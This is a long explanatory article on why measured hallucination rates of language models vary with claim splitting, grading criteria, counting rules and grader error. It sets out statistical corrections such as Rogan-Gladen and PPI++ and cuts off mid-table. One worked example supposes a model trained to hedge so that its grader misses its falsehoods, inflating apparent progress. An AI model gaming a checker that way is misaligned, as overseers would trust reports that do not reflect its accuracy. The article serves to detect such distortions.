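# Confounds in measuring hallucination in language models

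## What a hallucination rate measures and how it is computed

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, each a likely continuation of the text before it. Its false sentences read as smoothly as its true ones. A hallucination is a specific claim by the model that is false or, if the user supplied a source, not supported by that source. A hallucination rate is the share of a model's claims or answers that a checker marks as hallucinated. Developers publish these rates when they release models and treat a falling rate as progress. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that one of the company's new models makes roughly 60% fewer factual errors than its predecessor, measured as a rate.

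Measuring a hallucination rate takes several steps. Someone chooses the prompts, and the model answers them. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another language model, labels each claim or answer as containing a hallucination or not. A counting rule then turns the labels into a percentage. The people who run the test make a decision at every step, and different decisions produce different rates for the same model.

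### One answer, from prompt to verdict

Suppose a tester asks for a short description of the Golden Gate Bridge and the model writes: "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937. Joseph Strauss was its chief engineer, and he sketched the first design on a restaurant napkin. The main span measures 1,280 metres, and it held the record for the longest suspension span until 1981. Go early in the morning if you can." Most of this is true. But the bridge held the record only until 1964, when the Verrazzano-Narrows Bridge opened in New York, and the napkin story has no source.

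One verdict on the whole passage would throw most of that information away, so graders of long answers usually split the text first. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) sets out the common procedure: a language model breaks each sentence into small claims, a retrieval step fetches evidence for each claim, a verifier compares claim with evidence, and a last step adds up the verdicts. Each small claim has to follow from the original sentence and has to make sense on its own, so "it held the record" becomes "the Golden Gate Bridge held the record". The splitter also settles what counts as a claim in the first place. The splitting prompt in *TriQua* (2026) leaves out pure advice, and under that rule the sentence about going early disappears. Five claims remain:

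1. The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937.
2. Joseph Strauss was the chief engineer of the Golden Gate Bridge.
3. Joseph Strauss sketched the first design on a restaurant napkin.
4. The main span of the Golden Gate Bridge measures 1,280 metres.
5. The Golden Gate Bridge held the record for the longest suspension span until 1981.

A splitter that stopped at whole sentences would find three claims here, and one falsehood in five would become one in three.

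Next, the grader needs a source to check the claims against. Many benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) come with an answer key, a list of reference answers. For a question about the bridge, the key might contain only "1937", which settles claim 1 and leaves the other four open. When the user has given the model a document, the grader checks the claims against that document instead. *CLATTER* (2025), a method for this setting, marks each component of a claim as supported, contradicted or neutral, and treats the claim as unsupported if even one component is neutral. If the document were a tourist leaflet that omits Strauss, claim 2 would therefore be marked unsupported even though it is true. A web search can check more of the claims. It would confirm claims 1, 2 and 4 and find the year 1964, which contradicts claim 5.

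OpenAI describes a pipeline of this last kind in the system card for GPT-5, the safety report released with those models in 2025. An older OpenAI model, o3, listed the factual claims in each response that were relevant to the prompt. Other instances of o3 then checked the claims in batches of ten, using a browsing tool, and marked each one true, false or unsure. Because o3 was also one of the models being tested, it graded its own answers as well as GPT-5's.

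A search finds no evidence for or against claim 3, the one about the napkin, and protocols differ on how to label such a claim. The checking prompt in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) has a third verdict for these cases, "Insufficient Information". In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), the checker may consult only Wikipedia and has only two verdicts, and it marks a claim without evidence as unsupported, just as it does a refuted one. Claim 3 therefore counts as a hallucination only under the second protocol.

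### Reference faithfulness and factual correctness

Grading an answer against a reference and grading it against the facts can give opposite verdicts, even when neither grader makes a mistake. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines both criteria. Under reference faithfulness, an answer contains a hallucination if the reference doesn't support every claim in it. Under factual correctness, it contains one only if a claim contradicts the reference or a specific claim (a name, a date, a number) is untrue.

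If the question is "In what year did the Golden Gate Bridge open?" and the key contains only "1937", a model that answers "1937" passes on both faithfulness and correctness. A model that answers "1957" fails on both, as does one that answers "1937, and Gustave Eiffel was the chief engineer". If the model answers "1937, and Joseph Strauss was the chief engineer", a faithfulness grader marks a hallucination because the key doesn't mention Strauss, but a correctness grader does not because the detail is true. The graders disagree because a reference can fail to support a claim without contradicting it. This is common with short keys, which neither support nor contradict almost anything a model adds to the answer.

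Neither criterion suits every task. A summary of a patient's file should not include a true statement that is absent from the file, and Valjakka and colleagues accept faithfulness as the proper target for summaries and for answers drawn from retrieved documents. The problem arises when a benchmark is presented as measuring correctness but its grader checks faithfulness. This mismatch is easy to miss because the terms are not used consistently. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) finds several overlapping classifications in use and concludes that the field is still working out its categories. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, uses "faithfulness hallucination" to mean an answer that misreads the question, which differs from both criteria above.

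### Counting: what goes over what

Once the claims are labeled, computing the rate means dividing one count by another. Suppose a model takes a ten-question test, declines two questions and answers eight. The eight answers contain 50 claims. The grader finds 40 supported and 4 false, and returns "insufficient information" on the other 6. Three answers contain at least one false claim, and two others contain at least one unverified claim but no false ones.

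| Counted as hallucinated | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 false claims | all 50 claims | 8% |
| 4 false claims | 44 claims with a definite verdict | 9.1% |
| 4 false and 6 unverified claims | all 50 claims | 20% |
| 3 answers with a false claim | 10 questions asked | 30% |
| 3 answers with a false claim | 8 questions attempted | 37.5% |
| 5 answers with a false or unverified claim | 8 questions attempted | 62.5% |

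All six rates describe the same eight answers and the same verdicts. The "insufficient information" verdicts warrant particular suspicion because they depend on how cautious the grader is. If a more cautious grader moved two of the four false claims into that category, the rate over definite verdicts would drop from 9.1% to 4.8% (2 of 42), even though the model's answers had not changed. The rate that counts unverified claims as hallucinations would stay at 20%.

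The hallucination rate per answer also depends on how long the answers are. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, an answer with five claims has a 23% chance of containing at least one falsehood, and one with twenty has a 64% chance.

The choice of unit also affects published comparisons between models. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 system card, reports errors in 12.9% of GPT-4o's claims and 9.6% of gpt-5-main's, a reduction of 26%. The share of responses with at least one major error is 20.6% for GPT-4o and 11.6% for gpt-5-main, a reduction of 44%. The measures also differ in severity, since only the claim rate includes minor errors. The newer model made fewer correct claims per response (5.9 against 6.8), so its answers were shorter on average. Shorter answers leave less room for error, which probably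 accounts for some of the larger drop in the response rate.

For short questions, the hallucination rate depends most on how refusals to answer are counted. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives results on SimpleQA, a benchmark of brief factual questions. The older o4-mini declined 1% of them, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The newer model's share of wrong answers is about two thirds lower over all questions, but less than a third lower over attempted questions (54% against 76%). *HalluScore* and Valjakka and colleagues do not count "I don't know" as a hallucination, but *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of hallucination detectors, counts a refusal as one. Under that rule the newer model would show no improvement, scoring 78% against o4-mini's 76%.

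Hallucination rates from successive reports also cannot be read as a trend, because the reports differ in which prompts they use and which errors they count. The production figures for GPT-5 cover prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT use and count only major errors in each response. The August 2026 figures count responses with any factual error, on prompts that OpenAI picked because models tend to fail on them. The figures in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) come from conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model. OpenAI warns that these later rates do not describe everyday use. Choosing prompts on which an old model failed also somewhat favors the new model, because a new model with the same overall error rate but different errors would fail on fewer of those prompts.

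### Confounds, and the difference between policy and pipeline

A confound here is anything other than the model's own tendency to state falsehoods that changes the measured rate. Some confounds come from the counting rule described above, and readers can often correct for them with simple arithmetic. Four others are harder to correct for. A grader that misses more falsehoods, or flags fewer true claims, lowers the rate even though the answers are the same. Wrong labels, which can come from errors in the answer key or from a model that filled in the verdicts, cause correct answers to be counted as hallucinations or real hallucinations to be missed. A rubric, which is a written list of often weighted criteria that a grader uses to score an answer, can reward features unrelated to truth, such as length. Finally, the pipeline around the model can remove falsehoods that the model still produces.

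That last case requires distinguishing the policy from the pipeline. The policy is the model's own behavior, as determined by its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), without added machinery. The pipeline is everything around the model at the time of use: search, prompts, detectors, repeated sampling, and editing of the output. Without search, a model asked about the bridge writes "until 1981". With a search tool, the same model finds a page with the correct year and writes "until 1964". The user gets a better answer, but the weights have not changed, so the user will read "1981" again when the search tool is down.

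Published error rates are lower when search is on. On the part of the LongFact benchmark that asks for detailed answers about particular people, places and other things, o3 made errors in 7.9% of its claims without search, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, and in 5.1% with it, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. That is a reduction of 35% with no new training. The corresponding figures for gpt-5-thinking are 1.4% and 0.8%. Comparing the two models with search off for both is a fair comparison of their policies. Comparing o3 without search to gpt-5-thinking with search would attribute the search engine's contribution to the new weights. The effects of the policy and the search engine are not fully separate, because OpenAI also trained the GPT-5 models to browse effectively, and skill at using a tool is part of the policy.

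### Agreement with humans, and Cohen's kappa

Most of these rates depend on an automated grader, which testers usually validate by having humans judge some of the same items and reporting the percentage on which the two agree. When hallucinations are rare, that percentage greatly overstates how well the grader detects them. If a human correctly labels 1,000 claims, 50 of which are hallucinations, a grader that passes every claim agrees with the human on 950 of them, or 95%, while finding no hallucinations.

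Cohen's kappa corrects for this by removing the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave its verdicts at random, at its usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The human flags 5% of the claims and the lazy grader flags none, so p_e = 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, and kappa is 0. A grader that catches 25 of the 50 hallucinations and wrongly flags 25 true claims also agrees with the human on 950 claims. This grader and the human each flag 5%, so p_e = 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, and kappa is 0.045 / 0.095, or about 0.47. If half of all claims were hallucinations and both graders flagged half, chance agreement would be 0.5, and the same 95% agreement would give a kappa of 0.90.

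The two human annotators in the study by Valjakka and colleagues agreed on 90.3% of 300 answers, with a kappa of 0.81. That is a strong result because between 38% and 51% of answers contained hallucinations, depending on the model. If each annotator had flagged only 5% of the answers, the same 90.3% agreement would have given a kappa slightly below zero.

This makes a bare agreement percentage hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that the grader it used on ChatGPT conversations agreed with humans on 75% of claims. Kappa would be 0.5 if both sides had flagged half of the claims in that check, but about 0.02 if both had flagged 15%. Kappa also shifts with how common hallucinations are. A grader that catches 90% of hallucinations and passes 95% of true claims has a kappa of 0.85 when half the claims are hallucinations and 0.61 when 5% are. Kappa also doesn't show which side is right when the two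 disagree. OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the humans did.

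## How grader errors distort a measured rate, and how far statistics can correct it

An automated grader can miss hallucinations or flag correct claims. Its sensitivity is the share of hallucinations it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct claims it passes. A tester who knows both numbers can calculate how the grader will distort any true hallucination rate, and can sometimes correct for the distortion.

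### From the true rate to the measured rate

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, 100 of them hallucinations, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The grader flags 80 of the 100 hallucinations. It also flags 5% of the 900 true claims, which adds 45. The measured rate is therefore 12.5%, although the true rate is 10%. In general:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

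Now suppose the developer releases a new model that hallucinates half as often. The true rate is 5%, and the same grader measures 4% + 4.75% = 8.75%. The measured rate has fallen from 12.5% to 8.75%, a drop of 30% rather than the true 50%.

False flags cause this compression. They come from true claims, so they don't go away as the model improves, and even a model that never hallucinated would score 5% with this grader. At high rates, missed hallucinations outnumber false flags, so a model with a true rate of 40% would score 35%. The two errors cancel at a true rate of 20%, and below that the grader overstates the rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90. For that grader, the errors cancel at 25%. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the model's true rate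 as well as on the grader.

Rearranging the formula separates the two effects:

measured rate = (1 − specificity) + J × true rate

J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, known as Youden's J after the statistician who proposed it for diagnostic tests in 1950. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that flags true and false claims equally often has a J of 0, and its verdicts carry no information. The grader in the example has a J of 0.75. If its errors are the same for both models, the first term drops out when the tester subtracts one measured rate from the other:

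difference in measured rates = J × difference in true rates

The true difference of 5 points is measured as 3.75 points. This constant error makes progress look smaller than it is. As long as J is positive, the error can't create the appearance of progress where there is none or reverse the direction of a real change, apart from chance variation in the sample.

(Most of the statistical papers on this subject count a correct answer as the positive outcome. What they call sensitivity is therefore specificity when hallucinations are the positive outcome, and vice versa. J is the same under both conventions.)

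### When the grader's errors differ between models

Differential error, meaning grader error that differs between the two models, is more dangerous. Suppose the new model hallucinates exactly as often as the old one, at 10%, but its developer has trained it to hedge. The grader misses more false claims when they are hedged with "probably" or "as far as I know", so its sensitivity falls to 0.60. Out of 1,000 claims, it now flags 60 of the 100 hallucinations and 45 of the 900 true claims, for a measured rate of 10.5%. The old model's measured rate was 12.5%, so the new model appears to hallucinate 16% less often even though the true rate is the same.

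Correcting for grader error with the sensitivity and specificity measured on the old model makes the error in the comparison worse. Subtracting the 5% of false flags and dividing by 0.75 gives the new model a rate of (10.5 − 5) / 0.75 = 7.3%. The old model's corrected rate is 10%, so the apparent gain becomes 27%. The correction treats hallucinations the grader failed to flag as if they had not occurred, and dividing by 0.75 enlarges that mistake by a third.

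A one-point change in specificity distorts the measured rate far more than a one-point change in sensitivity, because true claims outnumber hallucinations nine to one in this example. If the new model's style raised the grader's specificity from 0.95 to just over 0.97, the measured rate would drop by 2 points, the same as when sensitivity fell from 0.80 to 0.60. A tester would need many human labels to detect such a small change in specificity.

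The direction of the effect has to be measured. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found the reverse of the invented example. When the researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers, graders from 2024 marked more correct answers as wrong. A model that learned to hedge would have looked worse under those graders. The effect may also arise when the grader and the model being graded belong to the same family. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes graders that are overconfident about answers from models of their own family, which would matter whenever a company uses its own grader to compare its model with a competitor's.

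High agreement with humans does not rule out differential error. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated graders with various biases and ran ordinary significance tests on their raw verdicts. Even at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, the tests could report a difference between two equally good conditions about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Arawjo also built a synthetic example in which bias hides a real gain. A developer adds style rules that improve a system's written feedback by 1.5 points on a 25-point scale but also shorten it. Because the grader favors longer feedback, it scores the better version 0.08 points lower. The developer then hand-labels 15 items per version and finds an agreement of 0.83, which most researchers would accept as validation.

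### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

A tester who knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues adapted it to language-model graders. The tester first needs a calibration set of claims that both humans and the grader have labeled. The tester estimates sensitivity from the claims that humans marked as hallucinations and specificity from the rest. The grader then labels the full test set, and the tester puts the share it marks as hallucinations into the formula, along with the sensitivity and specificity. For the old model above, that gives (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75, or 10%.

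The Rogan-Gladen estimator is valid if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the calibration set as on the test set, even if the hallucination rate differs. When hallucinations are rare, the tester can therefore add extra ones to the calibration set, provided they are as hard to catch as those in the test set. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, the share of correct answers was 50% in the test set and ranged from 25% to 75% in the calibration set. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, while the other corrections they tried became biased.

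Lee and colleagues also checked the confidence intervals in 10,000 simulated runs, each with 1,000 test items and 200 human labels. For most true rates, 95% intervals computed from the raw verdicts almost never contained the true value. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

The price is width. Write h for the true hallucination rate, m for the measured rate and n for the number of machine-graded claims, and let a and b be the numbers of hallucinated and correct claims in the calibration set. Then the variance of the estimate is approximately

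[ m(1 − m)/n + h² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/a + (1 − h)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/b ] / J²

Grading more claims by machine shrinks only the first term, because the other two depend on human labels. The sum of the three terms is then divided by the square of J, which multiplies the variance by 1.8 when J is 0.75 and by 11 when J is 0.30. Lee and colleagues tried the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. The correction reduced the bias for all six models tested, but the 95% intervals were between 18 and 27 percentage points wide.

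If humans have to label claims anyway, the tester could skip the grader and estimate the hallucination rate from the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which the Rogan-Gladen estimator has lower variance than this simpler estimate. For a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity, the condition requires a J of at least 0.71 when half the claims are hallucinations, and about 0.86 when 10% are. The estimator is therefore harder to justify at the low hallucination rates developers hope to report. None of the seven graders they examined on Chatbot Arena met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons between answers.

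### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects a measured rate without estimating the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the grader labels 5,000 claims by one model, and humans label a random 200 of them. The humans find 21 hallucinations in the 200 (10.5%) and the grader flags 26 (13%), so the grader overstates the rate by 2.5 points on this sample. The grader flags 12.5% of the other 4,800 claims. Subtracting the 2.5 points gives an estimated true rate of 10.0%.

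A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ, for how far to trust the grader:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate on the other claims − grader's rate in the sample)

In the example this is 10.5% + λ × (12.5% − 13%). The grader flagged slightly more in the sample than elsewhere, which suggests that the sample contains more than its share of hallucinations, so the formula lowers the human figure a little. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI. Setting it to 0 ignores the grader and leaves 10.5%. PPI++ uses the value that minimizes the variance, and Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give it as

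λ = [n / (n + L)] × J × h(1 − h) / [m(1 − m)]

where L is the number of human labels and n is the number of claims that only the grader has labeled. With a true rate of 10% and the grader from the earlier example, λ is about 0.59 and the estimate comes to 10.2%. As J approaches zero, λ does too, and the estimate falls back on the human labels.

PPI and PPI++ require the human-labeled claims to be a random sample of the claims whose rate the tester wants to know. Labels from an older model don't meet this requirement, nor does a set made up mostly of claims the grader flagged. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications to AI evaluation assume a sampling scheme that doesn't depend on earlier results, although newer variants can handle labels chosen based on those results. Arawjo adds that testers must not adjust the grader's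 prompt after looking at the labeled sample. The adjusted grader would fit those claims unusually well, which would make the correction too small.

Applying the variance formulas of Lee and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues to a true rate of 10%, with 5,000 graded claims and 200 random human labels, gives the following 95% margins of error in percentage points:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ | Human labels alone |
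|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.94 | ±2.0 | ±1.8 | ±4.2 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.75 | ±4.6 | ±3.1 | ±4.2 |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.55 | ±6.7 | ±3.5 | ±4.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | ±19.4 | ±4.1 | ±4.2 |

Rogan-Gladen and PPI++ perform about equally with an excellent grader. With the grader from the running example, Rogan-Gladen does worse than the 200 human labels alone, and at a J of 0.30 it is useless. PPI++ never does much worse than the human labels alone, but it hardly improves on them when the grader is poor.

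Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 2,000 items. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those of PPI++. They also compared the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders and J ranging from 0.14 to 0.46. With human labels for a tenth of the votes, 90% intervals from Rogan-Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide, out of a possible 100. Those from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide, but the 40 to 50 human labels available in each comparison would give intervals no wider than that on their own.

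PPI++ is therefore the better default when the tester can draw a random sample for human labeling from each model's own output. Rogan-Gladen remains useful when the calibration set comes from somewhere else. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a third method, which calibrates a grader's continuous scores instead of its yes-or-no verdicts. It needed far fewer labels than Rogan-Gladen, but the paper describes Rogan-Gladen as more robust when the tester can't control how the calibration data were collected.

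### One calibration for two models

Because Rogan-Gladen doesn't need labels from the model under test, a developer may want to calibrate the grader once, on the current model, and reuse the result for every later one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies how this reuse affects comparisons between models. The study covers accuracy grading, where the grader decides whether an answer is right, and does not test hallucination, but the algebra is the same for both.

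In Fiedler's simulations, one model is truly 5 points more accurate than the other. Fiedler first fixed the gap in J between the models at 0.05 and lowered J. Rogan-Gladen with a shared calibration missed the true difference too often even at moderate J, and low J made the bias worse. In the second set of runs, Fiedler fixed J at 0.3 for the weaker model and widened the gap. By the time the gap reached 0.3, the shared correction had more bias and less reliable intervals than the raw verdicts. PPI++ with separate labels for each model did much better in both sets, though Fiedler points out that the simulated conditions suited it.

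A formula in the paper's appendix shows where the bias comes from. With hallucinations as the positive outcome, the corrected rate of a model that borrows another model's calibration is off by

[ h × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − h) × (change in specificity) ] / J of the calibrated model

For the hedging model, this is 0.10 × (−0.20) / 0.75, or −2.7 points, which is the gap between its true rate of 10% and the corrected rate of 7.3%.

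Fiedler then tried the methods on real answers to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. Because the benchmark has an answer key, the true difference between models is known. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote out their reasoning on 717 biology and 1,290 math questions. Fiedler removed the final answer letter and had two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, judge whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. A random third of the questions was the calibration set. The shared version of Rogan-Gladen used labels for Qwen's answers only, as though Qwen were the current model and Gemma 3 a possible replacement with no labeling budget.

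On biology questions, Mistral Large graded Qwen's answers with a J of 0.38 and Gemma 3's with a J of 0.09. Most of the gap came from false flags, because the grader rejected about 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers and about 1% of Qwen's. A mismatch between the prompt and the answer key may be partly responsible. The grader was asked to judge whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, but the answer key records only whether the final letter was right, so a model that often reached the right letter through thin reasoning would get more false flags.

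The results below are Gemma 3's error rate minus Qwen's, in percentage points. A negative number means that Gemma 3 made fewer errors.

| | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 | Math, Mistral Large | Math, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | −4.8 | −4.8 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | +12.7 | +11.5 | +4.6 | +3.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | +33.0 | +21.8 | +8.9 | +5.7 |
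| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | +0.2 | +6.6 | +3.7 | +0.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | −14.9 | −13.7 | +0.9 | +0.8 |

Gemma 3 was the better model on biology, with errors in 23.4% of its answers against Qwen's 28.2%, but the raw verdicts of both graders favored Qwen. With Mistral Large as the grader, the shared calibration nearly tripled Qwen's apparent lead, from 12.7 points to about 33 (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). When two models share one calibration, the specificity terms cancel and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J, here 12.7 / 0.38. Because J is positive and less than 1, a shared correction enlarges the raw difference without changing its sign, so it can't fix a comparison in which the raw verdicts favor the wrong model.

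With separate calibration, Rogan-Gladen no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but its interval ran from −53 to +64 points. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but exaggerated its size threefold, and its interval for Mistral Large also excluded the true value. Doubling the number of labels barely changed the estimate. When J is this low, PPI++ relies heavily on the labeled third of the questions, so anything unrepresentative about that third also affects the result.

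In math, which was supposed to be the easy case, J was between 0.40 and 0.67. For both graders, the confidence interval for the gap in J between the two models included zero, so a tester would have had no statistical reason to reject a shared calibration. Yet with the shared correction, Gemma 3 appeared to make significantly more errors, when the two models were practically tied. By Fiedler's formula, a mismatch too small to reach significance in J accounts for 5.4 of the 7.3 points by which the corrected rate for Gemma 3 was off under Mistral Large. PPI++ estimates were within about a point of the truth.

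Raw verdicts can also be right by luck, as two other subjects, law and engineering, show. On law, Mistral Large had a J below 0.2 for both models and greatly overstated the accuracy of each. It did so by almost the same amount, so the errors canceled and the raw difference between the models was 2.5 points, close to the true 2.6.

Fiedler recommends that testers report J for each model and the difference in J, both with confidence intervals, before they share a calibration. The interval for the difference should at least include zero, though this does not show that sharing is safe. The check requires human labels on both models, which removes much of the reduction in labelling that made sharing attractive. If the tester knows what drives the difference, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each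 group, and then combining them. Splitting claims into hedged and unhedged would fix the invented example, provided that the grader treats hedged claims from both models alike.

The errors on MMLU-Pro probably differ in size from those of a grader that checks claims with a search engine, since such a grader may have a much higher J. The same mechanism can still operate whenever error rates differ between models, and a small difference is enough when the models are close.

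### How many human labels a correction takes

The number of calibration labels needed depends on the hallucination rate, the precision required and J. In an unusually favorable example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels narrow a 95% interval to under 10 points. Their grader catches 70% of wrong answers and passes 30% of all answers, which is what it would do if every answer were wrong. The corrected accuracy is therefore zero, and the lower half of the interval disappears because accuracy can't be negative. If the same grader passed half of the answers, an interval that narrow would require nearly 900 labels by their formula, split equally between right and wrong answers.

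For PPI++, Arawjo gives a formula that converts human labels into the number that a study without a grader would need for the same precision:

effective labels = L / [1 − ρ² × (1 − L/N)]

Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model's hallucination rate is 5% where the old model's was 10%. The grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 on both models and has labeled 5,000 claims from each. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the human ones, ρ², is then 0.46 for the old model and 0.33 for the new one. For an 80% chance that the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero, the developer would need about 430 claims per model using human labels alone. With PPI++, about 260 human labels per model are enough, because they give the same precision as 460 human labels alone on the old model and 380 on the new one. The grader therefore reduces the total number of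 human labels needed by about 340, to 520.

The grader contributes less on the better model even though J is the same for both, because ρ² falls as hallucinations become rarer. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and abandoning a grader below 0.2. His general minimum of 30 human labels per condition would be far too low here, since 30 claims at a 10% rate contain about three hallucinations. The calculation also assumes that claims are independent. If one wrong premise makes five claims in an answer false, those five provide much less information than five claims from separate answers, and the developer will need more than 260.

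None of these methods can correct errors in the human labels, because they all adjust the grader's rate to match those labels. If the labelers miss one hallucination in five and never flag a true claim, PPI++ will converge on 8% for a model whose true rate is 10%, and extra labels will only narrow the interval around 8%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they treat human verdicts as the truth and assume that any disagreement between humans has been resolved. Treating human verdicts as the truth is doubtful for hard factual questions, since OpenAI's grader seems to have caught real errors that its human labelers missed. Calibrating against such labels would count some of the grader's correct catches as false flags and subtract them from the rate.

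Statistical correction also cannot fix a wrong criterion. If the labelers and the grader both check reference faithfulness, they will mostly agree, so J will be high, the confidence interval will be narrow, and the correction will barely change the measured rate. But a developer who publishes that rate as a rate of factual error will still be wrong.

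## Experiments that change the grader and keep the answers fixed

If two graders label the same answers and get different hallucination rates, the answering model can't be the cause of the difference. Several research groups have run such experiments, and the differences they found are often larger than the improvements developers announce from one model to the next.

Valjakka and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment. They drew 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA (trivia questions), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite a popular misconception). Three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) answered every question, producing 900 answers. One annotator labeled all of them for factual correctness and looked up claims that the short reference answer didn't settle. By these labels, Mistral-7B hallucinated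 in 51.0% of its answers, Llama-3-8B in 44.7% and Gemma-2-9B in 38.0%.

Seven language models then graded the same 900 answers. Four were commercial: GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4.7 from Anthropic. The other three were small open models: Qwen2.5-7B and two of the answering models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each grader used two main prompts. The faithfulness prompt told it to grade how faithful the answer was to the reference, without using outside knowledge. The correctness prompt told it to grade factual correctness and accept true details that the reference didn't mention.

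### Changing the definition in the prompt

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of Mistral-7B's 300 answers. It caught all 153 hallucinations the annotator had found, but it also flagged 144 of the 147 correct answers. Its measured hallucination rate was therefore 99%, 48 points above the annotator's. With the correctness prompt, it overstated the rate by less than 8 points. Changing the prompt had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.7, which overstated Mistral-7B's rate by about 3 points with the faithfulness prompt and 1 point with the correctness prompt.

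The table shows the hallucination rate, in percent, that each grader would produce with the faithfulness prompt (before the arrow) and the correctness prompt (after it). The graders' rates are calculated from the error counts that Valjakka and colleagues publish.

| Grader | Gemma-2-9B's answers | Llama-3-8B's answers | Mistral-7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 38.0 | 44.7 | 51.0 |
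| GPT-5.4 | 79.3 → 37.7 | 81.0 → 47.0 | 99.0 → 58.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 57.3 → 34.7 | 67.0 → 42.7 | 89.3 → 53.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 46.0 → 36.0 | 59.7 → 43.0 | 68.7 → 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.7 → 35.7 | 48.3 → 44.3 | 54.3 → 52.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.3 → 29.7 | 57.3 → 40.0 | 60.0 → 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.3 → 32.7 | 72.7 → 47.0 | 71.3 → 45.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.0 → 22.3 | 52.3 → 20.7 | 58.3 → 12.7 |

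Most of GPT-5.4's extra flags may be accurate verdicts on the question it was asked, because a short reference supports so little, so they don't show that it is a bad grader. Claude Opus 4.7 may have come closer to the human labels by applying the faithfulness instruction loosely. Valjakka and colleagues collected no human labels for faithfulness, so their data can't show which model applied that definition better, and they leave the cause of the difference open.

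Under the faithfulness prompt, switching the grader from GPT-5.4 to Claude Opus 4.7 lowers Mistral-7B's measured hallucination rate from 99.0% to 54.3%. The graders agree more under the correctness prompt, but switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5-nano still lowers the rate from 58.7% to 46.3%, a relative reduction of 21% on the same answers.

### Ruling out the length of the prompt

The correctness prompt was also longer than the faithfulness prompt and led the grader through a series of yes-or-no questions. This format alone might have produced better verdicts, so Valjakka and colleagues wrote two more prompts, one that put the faithfulness definition into the long format and one that stated the correctness definition in a few lines. GPT-5-mini graded all 900 answers with each of the four prompts in a single run.

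| Definition | Format | Cohen's kappa with the annotator | Share of correct answers flagged |
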